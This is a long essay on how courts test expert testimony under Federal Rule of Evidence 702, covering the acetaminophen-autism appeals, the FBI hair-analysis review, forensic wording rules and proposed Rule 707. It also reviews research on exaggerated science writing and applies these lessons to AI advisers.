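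Experts who weigh evidence in this way often use a list of considerations that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965. They ask, for example, how strong an association is, whether different investigators find it in different populations, whether it rises with the dose, whether the exposure came first, and whether a biological mechanism is plausible. Lawyers for industry object that because the list has no scoring system, experts are free to pick the evidence they like and call the result a method. Courts have responded by asking for more explanation. In litigation over the antidepressant Zoloft, an appeals court held in 2017 that experts must explain how they reached a conclusion on each consideration and how they weighed the considerations against one another.

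Weak studies can strengthen one another if they have different weaknesses. If one study measured exposure badly but recorded diagnoses well, and another did the reverse, an association that appears in both is harder to dismiss. Ten studies that all ignore the same alternative cause are not much better than one. An expert who combines studies therefore has to show that the strengths of some make up for the weaknesses of others. Judges who test each study's link to the conclusion can miss a case that is strong as a whole. But if they accept "the weight of the evidence" without asking how each study supports the conclusion, they can't tell a strong case from a set of studies with a common flaw.

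### How lawyers and appeals courts read the 2023 change

Both sides have money at stake. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually earn a share of what their clients recover, so they earn nothing if a judge excludes the experts and the case ends. One such ruling can end hundreds of claims against a manufacturer. When the committee consulted on the amendment, plaintiffs' lawyers objected that it would let judges take decisions away from juries. They can now cite the committee's note that experts have to be reliable but don't have to be right.

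Defence lawyers read the amendment as a correction of two decades of lax rulings. In *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, a survey for a meeting of defence lawyers, Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026) argue that the amendment ended any presumption in favour of admitting experts. By their count, ten of the thirteen federal appeals courts have arguably adopted this view. In one of their examples, appeal judges upheld the exclusion of an expert who had relied on incomplete information and had not properly ruled out other causes before blaming hail for damage to a building.

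They also report decisions they dislike. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit, by two votes to one, revived a case against Union Carbide and held that judges may not exclude an expert merely because they disagree with the expert's choice of data. In January 2026 the Federal Circuit restored two experts in a patent case and left the flaws in their work to cross-examination. That month, the Seventh Circuit upheld most of the exclusions in a suit over a lawnmower, but it allowed one expert to argue that the mower was defective without an independent brake, because other mowers on the market, including one of the manufacturer's own, had one.

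The count of ten courts is weaker evidence than it seems, because appeal judges defer to trial judges on these rulings. When they uphold an exclusion, they decide only that it was a permissible choice, and many of them might have upheld the opposite ruling too. Some judges doubt that anyone can say where the line between gatekeeper and decision-maker runs. At an October 2025 hearing over the heartburn drug Zantac, Judge Adalberto Jordan called that line "unintelligible", according to *Rutledge v. Walgreen*, a note by Lowenstein, a law firm that advises clients on such cases.

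### Acetaminophen and autism

The largest recent test concerns acetaminophen (paracetamol), the painkiller in Tylenol. It is one of the few drugs that pregnant women can take for pain and fever, and about 60 per cent of pregnant women in the US take it. Hundreds of families sued the manufacturer and several retailers for failing to warn that use in pregnancy could cause autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in the child. In December 2023, less than three weeks after the amendment took effect, Judge Denise Cote of the Southern District of New York excluded all five of the families' experts in *In re Acetaminophen* (2023). The defendants then won judgment in about 550 cases. In July 2026, the Second Circuit reinstated three of the experts in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026).

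| Expert | Opinion | Trial judge's main objection | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baccarelli, epidemiologist | Use in pregnancy causes autism and ADHD | Merged the two disorders and played down contrary studies | Restored |
| Hollander, psychiatrist | Researchers may analyse the two disorders together | Did not show that this works for questions of cause | Restored |
| Pearson, toxicologist | Animal studies make a causal link plausible | Brushed aside contradictory results | Restored |
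| Cabrera, birth-defects researcher | Use in pregnancy causes autism and ADHD | Did not explain how he weighed the Bradford Hill considerations | Exclusion upheld |
| Louie, pharmacologist | 28 days of use doubles the risk | Misreported the studies he relied on | Exclusion upheld |

Both courts rejected Louie's testimony, which is a clear example of an analytical gap. He said that taking acetaminophen for at least 28 days during pregnancy doubles the risk of autism and ADHD, and attributed this to three studies. None of the three recorded autism diagnoses. The one he relied on most did not record ADHD diagnoses either, but used questionnaires about the behaviour of three-year-olds. Louie also gave a total dose, between 18.2 and 112 grams, although that study states that it could not take dose into account because the mothers had not reported it.

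His threshold came from how the researchers had grouped the mothers. They put everyone who had used the drug for about four weeks or more into one group, which could include women who had taken it throughout pregnancy, and reported the group's average risk. To use invented numbers, if half of these women took it for a month and their children had no extra risk, while the other half took it for many months and their children had three times the usual risk, the group's average risk would be double the usual, even though 28 days of use did no harm. The Second Circuit cited *Joiner* and agreed that the gap between the data and his opinion was too great.

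Pearson's case is harder. Some rodents became more active after exposure and others less, and Pearson treated a change in either direction as a sign that acetaminophen disrupts the developing brain. Judge Cote called this *ipse dixit*, a claim resting only on the expert's word. The appeals court replied that Pearson had cited published guidance on variable results in animal studies, and had explained why each of three laboratory studies that found no harmful effect might have missed one. For example, one had tested rat brain cells several days before they matured. That is a fair defence of the narrow claim that acetaminophen can disturb development in laboratory animals. It does little to show that the drug causes ADHD in children, and animal results carry over to people so unreliably that the rest of the case has to come from human data.

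Most of that case rested on Baccarelli. In most of the human studies, the children of mothers who took acetaminophen had between one and two times the usual risk. Baccarelli gave particular weight to a study that measured the drug in newborns' first stools and found a ratio of 2.43, with a margin of error from 1.41 to 4.21. The researchers had not controlled for genetics, which matters a great deal because both disorders run strongly in families. Judge Cote applied a rule from earlier cases that experts must not go beyond the limits researchers place on their own studies. The Second Circuit thought she had stretched that rule. It held that a study with a known weakness can still be part of the argument if other studies address that weakness.

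The other studies only partly address the genetic explanation. The obvious way to check it is to compare siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy and not in the other. In one such study, the association with ADHD symptoms persisted, but in a later study of the same population, a doubled risk of an ADHD diagnosis disappeared when siblings were compared. Baccarelli argued that sibling comparisons tend to understate real effects, and conceded that it was unclear whether these two provided meaningful evidence about genetics. The combined argument is therefore weakest on genetics, the alternative explanation that most needs ruling out. The appeal judges considered this a dispute among reasonable scientists, which a jury should hear.

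Baccarelli had been more cautious outside court. A 2022 paper he co-wrote called for more work on confounding and generalizability before doctors changed their practice. Judge Cote observed that none of the five experts had published the conclusions they offered in the litigation.

In September 2025, with the appeal pending, the Trump administration linked Tylenol to autism and urged pregnant women to avoid it (The Straits Times, *US appeals court revives hundreds of private lawsuits linking Tylenol to autism*, 2026). Officials cited a review of 46 studies that Baccarelli and colleagues had published the month before. The review reported an association, but it advised women to take the lowest effective dose for the shortest time rather than avoid the drug. On the day of the announcement, the FDA wrote to doctors that many studies had described an association, but that nobody had established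 a causal relationship and there were contrary studies. The letter kept to the evidence, while the announcement turned a disputed association, found mostly with longer use, into advice for every pregnant woman with a headache or a fever. In an op-ed, *When Science Becomes a Litigation Strategy*, ATRA, a lobby that campaigns to restrict lawsuits against business, accused the White House of promoting junk science.

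The Second Circuit stated that its ruling had nothing to do with politicians' positions and did not decide whether acetaminophen causes either disorder. Critics attacked its reading of Rule 702. Drug and Device Law Blog's *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal* (2026), written from the defence side, complains that the court neglected the burden of proof. In Reason's *The Second Circuit's Problematic Rule 702 Analysis in its Recent Tylenol Decision* (2026), the law professor David Bernstein, who takes no position on the science, objects to a sentence in the ruling describing the gatekeeper's job as keeping out "junk science". He points out that much unreliable testimony is better than junk but still fails the rule.

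Bernstein is right about that sentence, but the court applied a stricter test than the sentence implies. It excluded Cabrera and Louie, both well-qualified scientists, because one had not explained how he weighed the evidence and the other had misdescribed his sources. Bernstein's complaint about deference is more serious. Under *Joiner*, appeal judges must uphold such rulings unless the trial judge abused her discretion, but much of the Second Circuit's opinion reads like a fresh assessment of the evidence.

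Law360's *Tylenol Maker Seeks 2nd Circ. Relook In Autism, ADHD Suits* reports that Tylenol's maker, Kenvue, and several retailers asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had wrongly restricted the trial judge's gatekeeping role. The judges refused, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*. Unless the Supreme Court steps in, the cases go back to the trial court, where the families will also have to show that the drug caused their own children's conditions.

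### What an AI adviser can take from the courts

An AI adviser should show how it gets from the data to its opinion, as *Joiner* required of experts. Given Louie's errors, it should first check whether the researchers measured the outcome named in the claim, and whether any threshold in the claim is a finding or merely the point at which they divided their sample. When it relies on several studies, it should tell the user which count most and what each adds, which Cabrera failed to do. Fluent, confident prose does not replace these steps, just as a professor's title does not replace them for an expert.

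A judge who finds too wide a gap between the data and an expert's opinion can exclude the opinion, and the side with the burden of proof then loses. An AI adviser can't resolve a question this way, because a pregnant woman with a fever tonight still has to decide whether to take acetaminophen. The adviser has to answer her, but it doesn't need to settle causation first. The 91 scientists and doctors who signed a 2021 statement on the drug recommended caution in pregnancy without concluding that it causes harm. Their critics replied that such advice could push women towards less safe drugs or leave fevers untreated.

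Courts also have safeguards that a chatbot's user lacks. The Second Circuit could admit disputed opinions because opposing experts would answer them and lawyers would cross-examine. Someone who asks an AI adviser usually gets one answer from one source, so the adviser has to present the best opposing evidence itself. For the woman with a fever, it could explain that some studies found more ADHD and autism in children whose mothers had used acetaminophen, but that in one large study the link with ADHD disappeared when researchers compared siblings, and nobody has shown that the drug is the cause. The doubled risk in that study concerned mothers who had taken the drug for four weeks or more, so it is poor evidence about one night's use. Untreated fever is also linked to poor outcomes in pregnancy, and other common painkillers carry risks of miscarriage or birth defects.

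## Overstated testimony and rules about wording

Unlike Louie, who misreported his sources, an expert can report sources correctly, use a sound method and still state the result too strongly. Hampikian, a DNA researcher at Boise State University, had students bag soda cans from an office as evidence and later test newly bought knives. According to a column in Jewish World Review, a faculty member's DNA turned up on the knives, though only the students had been near them. An expert could truthfully tell a jury that the DNA was on the knives but would be wrong to say that the faculty member had held them, and a more careful DNA analysis would not reveal the mistake.

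### The FBI's hair examiners

For decades, FBI examiners used microscopes to compare hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects. The method can rule out a suspect or show that two hairs look alike, but it can't show how many other people have similar hair, because nobody has collected national figures on how common the features are. If one person in a thousand had similar hair, a city of a million would contain about a thousand such people, and no examiner knew whether the true figure was one in a thousand or one in twenty.

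The Justice Department began reviewing old cases in 2012, after DNA tests had cleared people convicted partly on hair evidence. It identified nearly 3,000 cases from before 2000, when the FBI began routinely testing hairs for DNA as well. Reviewers read the transcripts of trials where an examiner had linked a hair to the defendant, and counted three kinds of statement as errors:

- The examiner stated or implied that the hair came from the defendant and nobody else.
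- The examiner gave a probability that the hair was the defendant's, or called such a match rare, as if there were statistics behind it.
- The examiner cited the number of hairs or cases they had worked on as evidence that the match was reliable.

Even the last of these can mislead, because a long career doesn't supply an error rate. Examiners seldom learn from casework when they have been wrong.

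The first results came out in April 2015. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), a joint announcement with the FBI, the Justice Department and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), reported errors in at least 90 per cent of the trial transcripts reviewed. According to NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, an examiner had given evidence against the defendant at trial in 268 of the roughly 500 cases reviewed by then, and 257 of those trials (96 per cent) included erroneous statements. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases. NACDL reports that 26 of 27 examiners made such errors, while the joint announcement, which also counts written reports, gives 26 of 28.

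Readers could easily overstate these figures too. Of the trials where the hair evidence helped the prosecution, 96 per cent included at least one erroneous statement. That figure doesn't measure how many hair comparisons were wrong or how many defendants were innocent. Houck and Budowle (2002) checked the comparisons themselves by using DNA to retest hairs from FBI casework, and found that 9 of 80 pairs that had looked alike under the microscope came from different people. A method with that record can still help an investigation, but it cannot support a claim that a hair came from one person and nobody else.

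The problem also spread beyond one laboratory. FBI examiners had taught the same techniques to between 500 and 1,000 state and local analysts, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *FBI Admits Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases* (2015).

### From a phone call to Rule 702(d)

The following year, in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology examined other methods of matching marks and traces. It asked whether empirical studies had shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and then whether the examiner had applied it reliably. The council accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method, but calculated from one study that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306, and from another that they could be as frequent as 1 in 18. It also called it "not scientifically defensible"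 for an expert to claim an error rate of zero or to be "100 percent certain".

In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Daniel Capra, the reporter to the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, describes a 2016 phone call from the council's co-chair, Eric Lander. Lander asked for an official committee note setting standards for forensic testimony. Capra explained that the committee can publish notes only alongside a change to a rule. Lander asked whether the committee could "change a comma". It couldn't do that either, because a note has to explain the change it accompanies.

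Capra was convinced that something had to be done, and the committee spent several years considering what. It rejected four larger proposals.

| Proposal | Main objections |
|---|---|
| A separate rule for forensic experts, requiring empirical studies of the method, proof of the witness's skill and an accurate account of what a match means | Overlapped with Rule 702; no settled definition of "forensic"; singled out one group of experts |
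| A long note setting scientific standards | Went beyond the text of any rule; would soon be out of date |
| A manual of best practice | Outside the committee's powers; most courts had ignored earlier scientific reports |
| A new clause in Rule 702 against overstatement | Would start arguments over single words; arguably covered already |

The last proposal came closest to regulating what experts say. It would have required that an expert "does not overstate the conclusions that reasonably may be drawn" from reliable methods. In support, Capra gave the committee a digest of cases in which about a quarter of reported federal criminal decisions showed overstatement by a forensic expert. The Justice Department opposed the clause and said it was already writing its own guidelines. Lawyers for both plaintiffs and defendants also wrote in to object. Members worried that judges might have to rule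 on single words, such as "definitely" in an accident investigator's testimony that a driver "definitely" caused a crash by veering out of his lane.

Judge Thomas Schroeder, who chaired the subcommittee, found a compromise in rewording the existing Rule 702(d). The rule had required that "the expert has reliably applied" the methods to the facts. Since December 2023 it has required that "the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application" of them. A trial judge now starts from the opinion and, if it goes further than the method allows, excludes it because the expert
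misapplied the method. The amendment also allowed the committee to add a note, in which it tells forensic experts to avoid claiming complete certainty when their method is subjective and asks judges to obtain an error rate where possible.

Capra concedes that the change is subtle and that judges may not notice subtle rules. But the change avoids a problem with banning specific words, which is that the same word can be accurate in one case and an overstatement in another. An investigator can reasonably say that a car "definitely" crossed the line if three cameras filmed it, but not if the investigator inferred it from a dent. A judge can tell whether the word is justified only by comparing the opinion with the evidence behind it.

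### Permitted and forbidden phrases

The Justice Department's guidelines, the Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports, forbid the experts they cover from claiming a zero error rate or saying they hold a conclusion to a "reasonable degree of certainty", a phrase Capra dismisses as meaningless. The guidelines permit "source identification", which for marks left by a tool means that the examiner sees "extremely strong support" for a common source and extremely weak support for different sources.

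Capra heard the difference between a "source identification" and a "match" explained at four meetings and never understood it. The definition of a source identification sounds statistical, but according to the guidelines it is the examiner's opinion and has no statistical basis. A juror who hears that an examiner has identified the source of a mark will probably still think that this particular tool made the mark. The guidelines therefore remove the most extreme claims about certainty but leave the conclusion as broad as before. They also don't bind state examiners, who often testify about guns in federal trials, and a defendant can't enforce them.

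English courts require experts to disclose certain information, whereas the American guidelines mainly restrict their vocabulary. Under the Criminal Procedure Rules, an expert whose subject involves a range of opinion must summarise that range in the report and give reasons for their own view. An expert who can't give an opinion without qualification must state the qualification. The civil courts impose much the same duties. An expert in Baccarelli's position would have had to tell the court, before cross-examination, that other scientists attributed the association to genetics and why he disagreed.

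### Whether jurors notice

Rules about wording protect a defendant only if jurors respond to the wording. Lawyers assume they do. In a survey that Capra cites, 84 per cent of lawyers said how adamant an expert was mattered when choosing one, and 64 per cent of experts believed being willing to draw firm conclusions helped them get hired. This explains why experts overstate, but it doesn't show how jurors respond.

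Experiments with mock jurors suggest that many changes of wording make little difference. *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2013) reports two studies in which laypeople judged a case involving a fingerprint match. The examiner's description of the match ranged from a simple statement to a detailed claim of near certainty, but this had little effect on whether participants thought the suspect was guilty. Participants did give the fingerprint less weight when the examiner admitted that an error was possible, whether in the examiner's own evidence or under cross-examination.

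Garrett, Scurich and Crozier found something similar for guns in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (2020). They ran two experiments with about 200 online participants for each version of the testimony. Some versions used phrases common among examiners, and others used more cautious ones that government bodies had recommended or judges had ordered. Participants convicted more often when the examiner declared a match than when there was none, but most of the differences in phrasing had no effect on verdicts or on how likely participants thought it was that the defendant's gun had fired the bullet. Among the cautious versions, only the statement that the examiner "cannot exclude" the defendant's gun lowered both the conviction rate and that estimate.

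The other phrases all attribute the bullet to the defendant's gun, with more or less confidence, while "cannot exclude" leaves open that another gun fired it. This is close to the difference between a hedge and a scope limit, so the result is a reason to expect more from scope limits than from hedges. The evidence is indirect, however, because participants judged guilt without deliberating with other jurors, and nobody asked them to act on a claim about their own health.

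The experiments also cast doubt on how well cross-examination exposes a weak opinion. In the firearms study, adding a cross-examination did not change the pattern of verdicts. Cross-examination in a real trial may be longer and more skilful, but the result suggests that an examiner's overstatement can survive some questioning.

### Proposed Rule 707

Since 2023 the committee has been considering evidence generated by software, which nobody can cross-examine. Suppose a police officer runs a photograph through facial-recognition software and tells the jury about the match. If an expert had relied on the software, Rule 702 would apply. But the officer offers no expert opinion, so the jury might hear the result without any test of its reliability.

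The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. (Capra had used the same number for his rejected rule on forensic experts.) The committee's draft applied to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover the same evidence from a witness. It would have required such evidence to meet Rule 702's four requirements, but it exempted "simple scientific instruments".

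The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony and parties should not be able to use it to avoid the tests that experts face. But groups that usually oppose each other both objected. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally sides with business, argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence rather than keep it out. Plaintiffs' lawyers objected in the American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026). According to the law firm Proskauer, they complained that the rule was too broad and might cover location data and surveillance footage that courts admit routinely. Other critics thought it too narrow because it covers only evidence that a party admits came from a machine,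 and so does not address fakes. Some worried about the cost of hiring experts to analyse complex systems.

The committee also heard disagreement about whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department said the rule "would serve little purpose", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), a witness reported finding no case in which a party offered a generative model's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already offer AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The witness's claim and theirs can both be true, because AI evidence includes facial recognition, which doesn't generate text or images.

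On 7 May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to send Rule 707 forward. Its report to its parent body, the Standing Committee, for a meeting on 3 and 4 June lists the rule for information only. The report includes a revised draft that replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof.

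On extrapolation, the accompanying draft note says that judges should consider whether the system's training data represent the population in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances. A program that recognises faces well in one group might do badly in another, and its average accuracy would not reveal this. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can describe the system's training and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

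The committee postponed further work until the autumn so it could consult AI specialists. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version of the rule was at least three years from taking effect. LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, describes the October session in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* as a chance to ask whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes are needed.

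The committee met in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, where a policy lawyer from OpenAI doubted that any scientific method would ever detect AI images. It reports no outcome for Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Rule 707 is still a draft and has no legal force.

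### A chatbot in the witness box

Even if judges adopt Rule 707, it will not cover a chatbot advising someone at home. The reasoning behind it still applies, because an AI adviser's answer often serves the same purpose as an expert's opinion. In the draft note, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules raises the concern that AI cannot be cross-examined, and suggests that opponents could instead present their own data and experts, or show that the system has contradicted itself.

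A chatbot's user can do some of this by asking for the best evidence against an answer, or by asking the question again in a new conversation and comparing the replies. But the user has to suspect a problem first. A parent who reads that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" has no reason to ask about thyroid cancer in the family, whereas an opposing expert would know to raise it. A second answer from the same model may also contain the same mistake.

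The draft note recommends that judges consider telling jurors that AI evidence can be wrong and that they should not trust it merely because a machine produced it. Chatbots often come with a similar warning. The fingerprint experiments suggest that admitting that an error is possible can make people more cautious, but people can't use a warning attached to every answer to work out which answers call for caution. The parent needs to know about the thyroid risk, which a general notice that AI makes mistakes doesn't mention.

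The check before trial is easier to reproduce because it doesn't depend on the user knowing what to ask. Developers or outside testers can take the judge's role and compare a model's claims with the evidence before anyone relies on them. The FBI's reviewers had to read transcripts years after the verdicts, when some defendants had already been executed. Testers can instead give a model the same clinical trial a thousand times, change one detail such as the patients' ages, and see whether its conclusion changes.

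## How human science writing widens findings

Testers who compare a model's claims with the evidence need to know how claims usually go beyond it. Researchers have studied this most closely in human writing about science, as findings pass from journal articles into press releases and news stories. Language models learn from all three, and an AI adviser may use any of them when someone asks what a study means.

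### Four ways a sentence outgrows its study

A *generic statement* is a present-tense claim about a whole category, with no word such as "some" or "most" to show how much of the category it covers. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* gives the example of a headline, "Exercise helps teens quit smoking", which would not be generic if it said "some teens". In UC Santa Cruz (2019), the psychologist Maureen Callanan contrasts "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "What 5-year-olds do". The second wording drops the sample, the setting and the date, and it is hard to refute because generics allow exceptions. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't, so one child who behaves differently doesn't refute a generic about children.

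Writers also present associations as causes. In an observational study, researchers record what people do without assigning anyone a treatment. If people who drink more wine get cancer more often, the wine may be the cause, but illness may also change how much people drink, or wine drinkers may differ in some other way that raises their risk. "Drinking wine increases cancer risk" is a claim about what would happen if someone drank more, which researchers don't test in an observational study.

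A finding about animals can read as a finding about people when the writer doesn't mention the animals. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) gives the example "a pregnant mother's stress level affects the brain of her unborn baby". Most readers will assume this is about women, even if the study was done on rats.

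Writers can also turn a result into advice. The finding alone doesn't justify this, because somebody has to judge that the benefit outweighs the drawbacks and that the reader resembles the people in the study.

### From the paper to the news

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerating research. Sumner and colleagues checked whether the exaggeration first appears in news stories or in the press releases behind them. They collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles the releases described and 668 related news stories. Coders recorded how direct the advice was in each text and whether the writer had applied animal results to people. For observational studies, they also placed the main claim on a seven-point scale that included "is associated with", "might increase" and, at the top, "increases".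 A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

By this measure, 40 per cent of releases exaggerated the advice, 33 per cent exaggerated a causal claim, and 36 per cent exaggerated what a study of animals or cells meant for people. Each percentage is a share of only the releases where that kind of exaggeration could arise. For advice, there were 213 such cases, in which the paper, the release or the news contained some advice. The release went beyond the paper in 85 of them, or 18 per cent of all 462 releases.

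When a press release made a stronger causal claim than the paper, 81 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when the release did not exaggerate the paper's claim. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that 70 to 85 per cent of the exaggerated stories, depending on the kind of exaggeration, followed a release that exaggerated in the same way, and that journalists introduced the exaggeration in the rest. Sumner and colleagues assign most of the responsibility to the scientists, because universities rarely issue a release without the scientists' approval.

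The same research group repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) again found a close link between exaggeration in releases and exaggeration in news for causal claims and animal studies, but no link for advice.

| Exaggeration | Releases from | Exaggerated releases | Exaggerated stories after an exaggerated release | Exaggerated stories after other releases |
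|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Association to cause | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Association to cause | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

Bratton and colleagues suspect that their measure of advice is faulty. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add a warning not to eat too much of it. The coders had to count that as exaggerated advice because the warning wasn't in the paper. The drop in animal exaggeration may also be due to greater openness about animal research. Some universities may have avoided mentioning animals so as not to reveal that they kept any, but from 2014 most of those in the sample had signed an agreement to be open about such research.

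The causal scale also has a weakness, because it counts a step from "associated with" to "might increase" as exaggeration, although readers don't consistently rank one above the other. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, used a stricter definition that counts only direct causal claims and "can cause" claims. A similar definition puts the 2011 rate at 19 per cent rather than 33. By the stricter measure, overstatement fell from 28 per cent of releases in the first half of 2014 to 13 per cent in the first half of 2015, just after the original study was widely publicised. The publicity may have made press officers more careful, but the 2011 rate was already below 28 per cent, so the 2014 rate may just have been unusually high.

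### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggeration helped press officers get their research into the news. In the 2011 sample, 59 per cent of the releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one story, compared with 52 per cent of the others. The figures were 57 and 50 per cent for causal claims, and 50 and 43 per cent for animal studies. None of these differences was statistically significant.

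This doesn't show that exaggeration fails to attract news coverage. All three differences favour the exaggerated releases, as do all three in the replication (12, 1 and 9 percentage points), and the margins of error allow for a gain of more than 20 points in every case. The six comparisons aren't fully independent, because one release can appear in several of them. But Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study of 129 releases by Schat and colleagues. In that study, exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news, a difference that was just statistically significant. A modest advantage is therefore quite possible. Even that would not show that the wording caused it, since universities may write more boldly about research that journalists would have covered anyway.

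### A randomized trial of press releases

Observational studies of exaggeration have the same limits as other observational studies. Journalists might exaggerate the same research that press officers do, for reasons that lie in the papers, without copying from the releases. For Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, the obvious next step was an experiment. Nine UK press offices sent them releases just before issue, 312 of which entered the analysis. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups:

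- They suggested wording for the headline and main claim that matched the type of study, such as "may increase" for an observational one.
- They suggested adding a statement about causation, for example that an observational study cannot show that wine caused the extra cancers.
- They suggested both changes.
- They suggested only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

Press officers could accept or refuse the researchers' corrections. The researchers then coded 2,257 news items without knowing which group each release had been in. Headlines matched the type of evidence 56 per cent of the time when the researchers had set out to correct the wording, and 52 per cent of the time when they had not. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62 and 60 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

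The trial was unlikely to find a large effect because press offices had become more careful on their own. In releases on observational studies, 82 per cent of the main claims were cautious in the groups without wording suggestions, compared with 91 per cent in the groups with them. The gap in news headlines was much larger when Adams and colleagues sorted releases by their final wording rather than by assigned group. News headlines matched the evidence in 60 per cent of cases after a well-worded release headline and 32 per cent after a badly worded one. That comparison isn't randomized, and offices that choose careful wording may also differ in the research they promote.

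For the statements about causation, the two analyses roughly agree. The suggestions raised the share of releases with such a statement from 17 to 40 per cent. About a fifth of stories repeated the statement when the release had one, and almost none included it otherwise. Copying at that rate would produce about 5 percentage points more stories with the statement in the groups that received the suggestion. The trial found a difference of that size, 15 per cent against 10, though it was not statistically significant.

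Four out of five stories still left out the caveat. An AI adviser that has only a news story therefore can't assume that the researchers stated no limits, and should look for the paper.

### Generic statements in journal articles

A scientific paper may itself overstate the evidence. Bratton and colleagues estimate that 40 per cent of the 168 observational papers in their sample made causal claims. *Narrative License*, from the University of Pennsylvania, reports that causal wording is common and growing in the titles and abstracts of 194,631 social-science articles based on cross-sectional studies, which measure everyone at a single point in time. A press officer who copies such a claim exactly does not exaggerate by Sumner's measure.

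Generic wording is even more common. For *Generic Language in Scientific Communication* (2019), the psychologist Jasmine DeJesus and three colleagues examined the titles, abstracts and short summaries of 1,149 articles from 11 psychology journals. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in *Recently in the sister blog* (2020), 89 per cent of the articles described results with generics, and 73 per cent did not mention the participants' race. Generics were more frequent in shorter texts. DeJesus reports in *How scientists communicate* (2020) that they made up 16 per cent of the sentences in abstracts and 40 per cent in "highlights", the brief lists of main results that some journals require.

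The researchers found no association between sample size and generic language, although one might expect bolder wording in larger studies if authors adjusted their claims to their evidence. Authors who described their participants' racial background used fewer generics, perhaps because writing the description reminded them who had taken part.

In three further experiments, 1,578 students and online workers read findings in different wordings. The generic version of one finding was "People with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information in the environment" (dysphoria is a persistently low mood). A more specific version began "Some people with dysphoria were less sensitive" and ended "under certain circumstances". Readers judged the generic versions more important. Authors who add limits may therefore make their work look less important than a competitor's, even when the two studies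 are equally good.

Journals differ a great deal, however. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* reports generics in 76.6 per cent of the texts sampled from *The Lancet* and 11.8 per cent of those from *JAMA*. Both are general medical journals, so subject matter is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Editors can probably reduce generics considerably.

### How laypeople, experts and models read generics

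Generics would do little harm if everyone read them as narrowly as their authors intended. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do, using a survey of 432 participants. Of these, 192 were laypeople with at most a bachelor's degree, and 240 had higher degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each participant read 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles in leading journals. Six were generic, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six were in the past tense, and six were hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Each conclusion appeared in all three forms across the survey, but each participant saw only one of them.

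Participants rated each conclusion on three five-point scales: how widely it applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The researchers put the same questions to two models from 2025, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and collected 50 responses from each model, each in a new chat.

Across all groups, putting a conclusion in the past tense lowered its perceived reach by 0.36 points compared with the generic form, and adding a hedge lowered it by 0.30. Past-tense conclusions were slightly more credible than generics (by 0.05 points), while hedged ones were less credible (by 0.14). The groups differed more in how they rated the generics.

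| Group | Reach | Credibility | Likelihood of further use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
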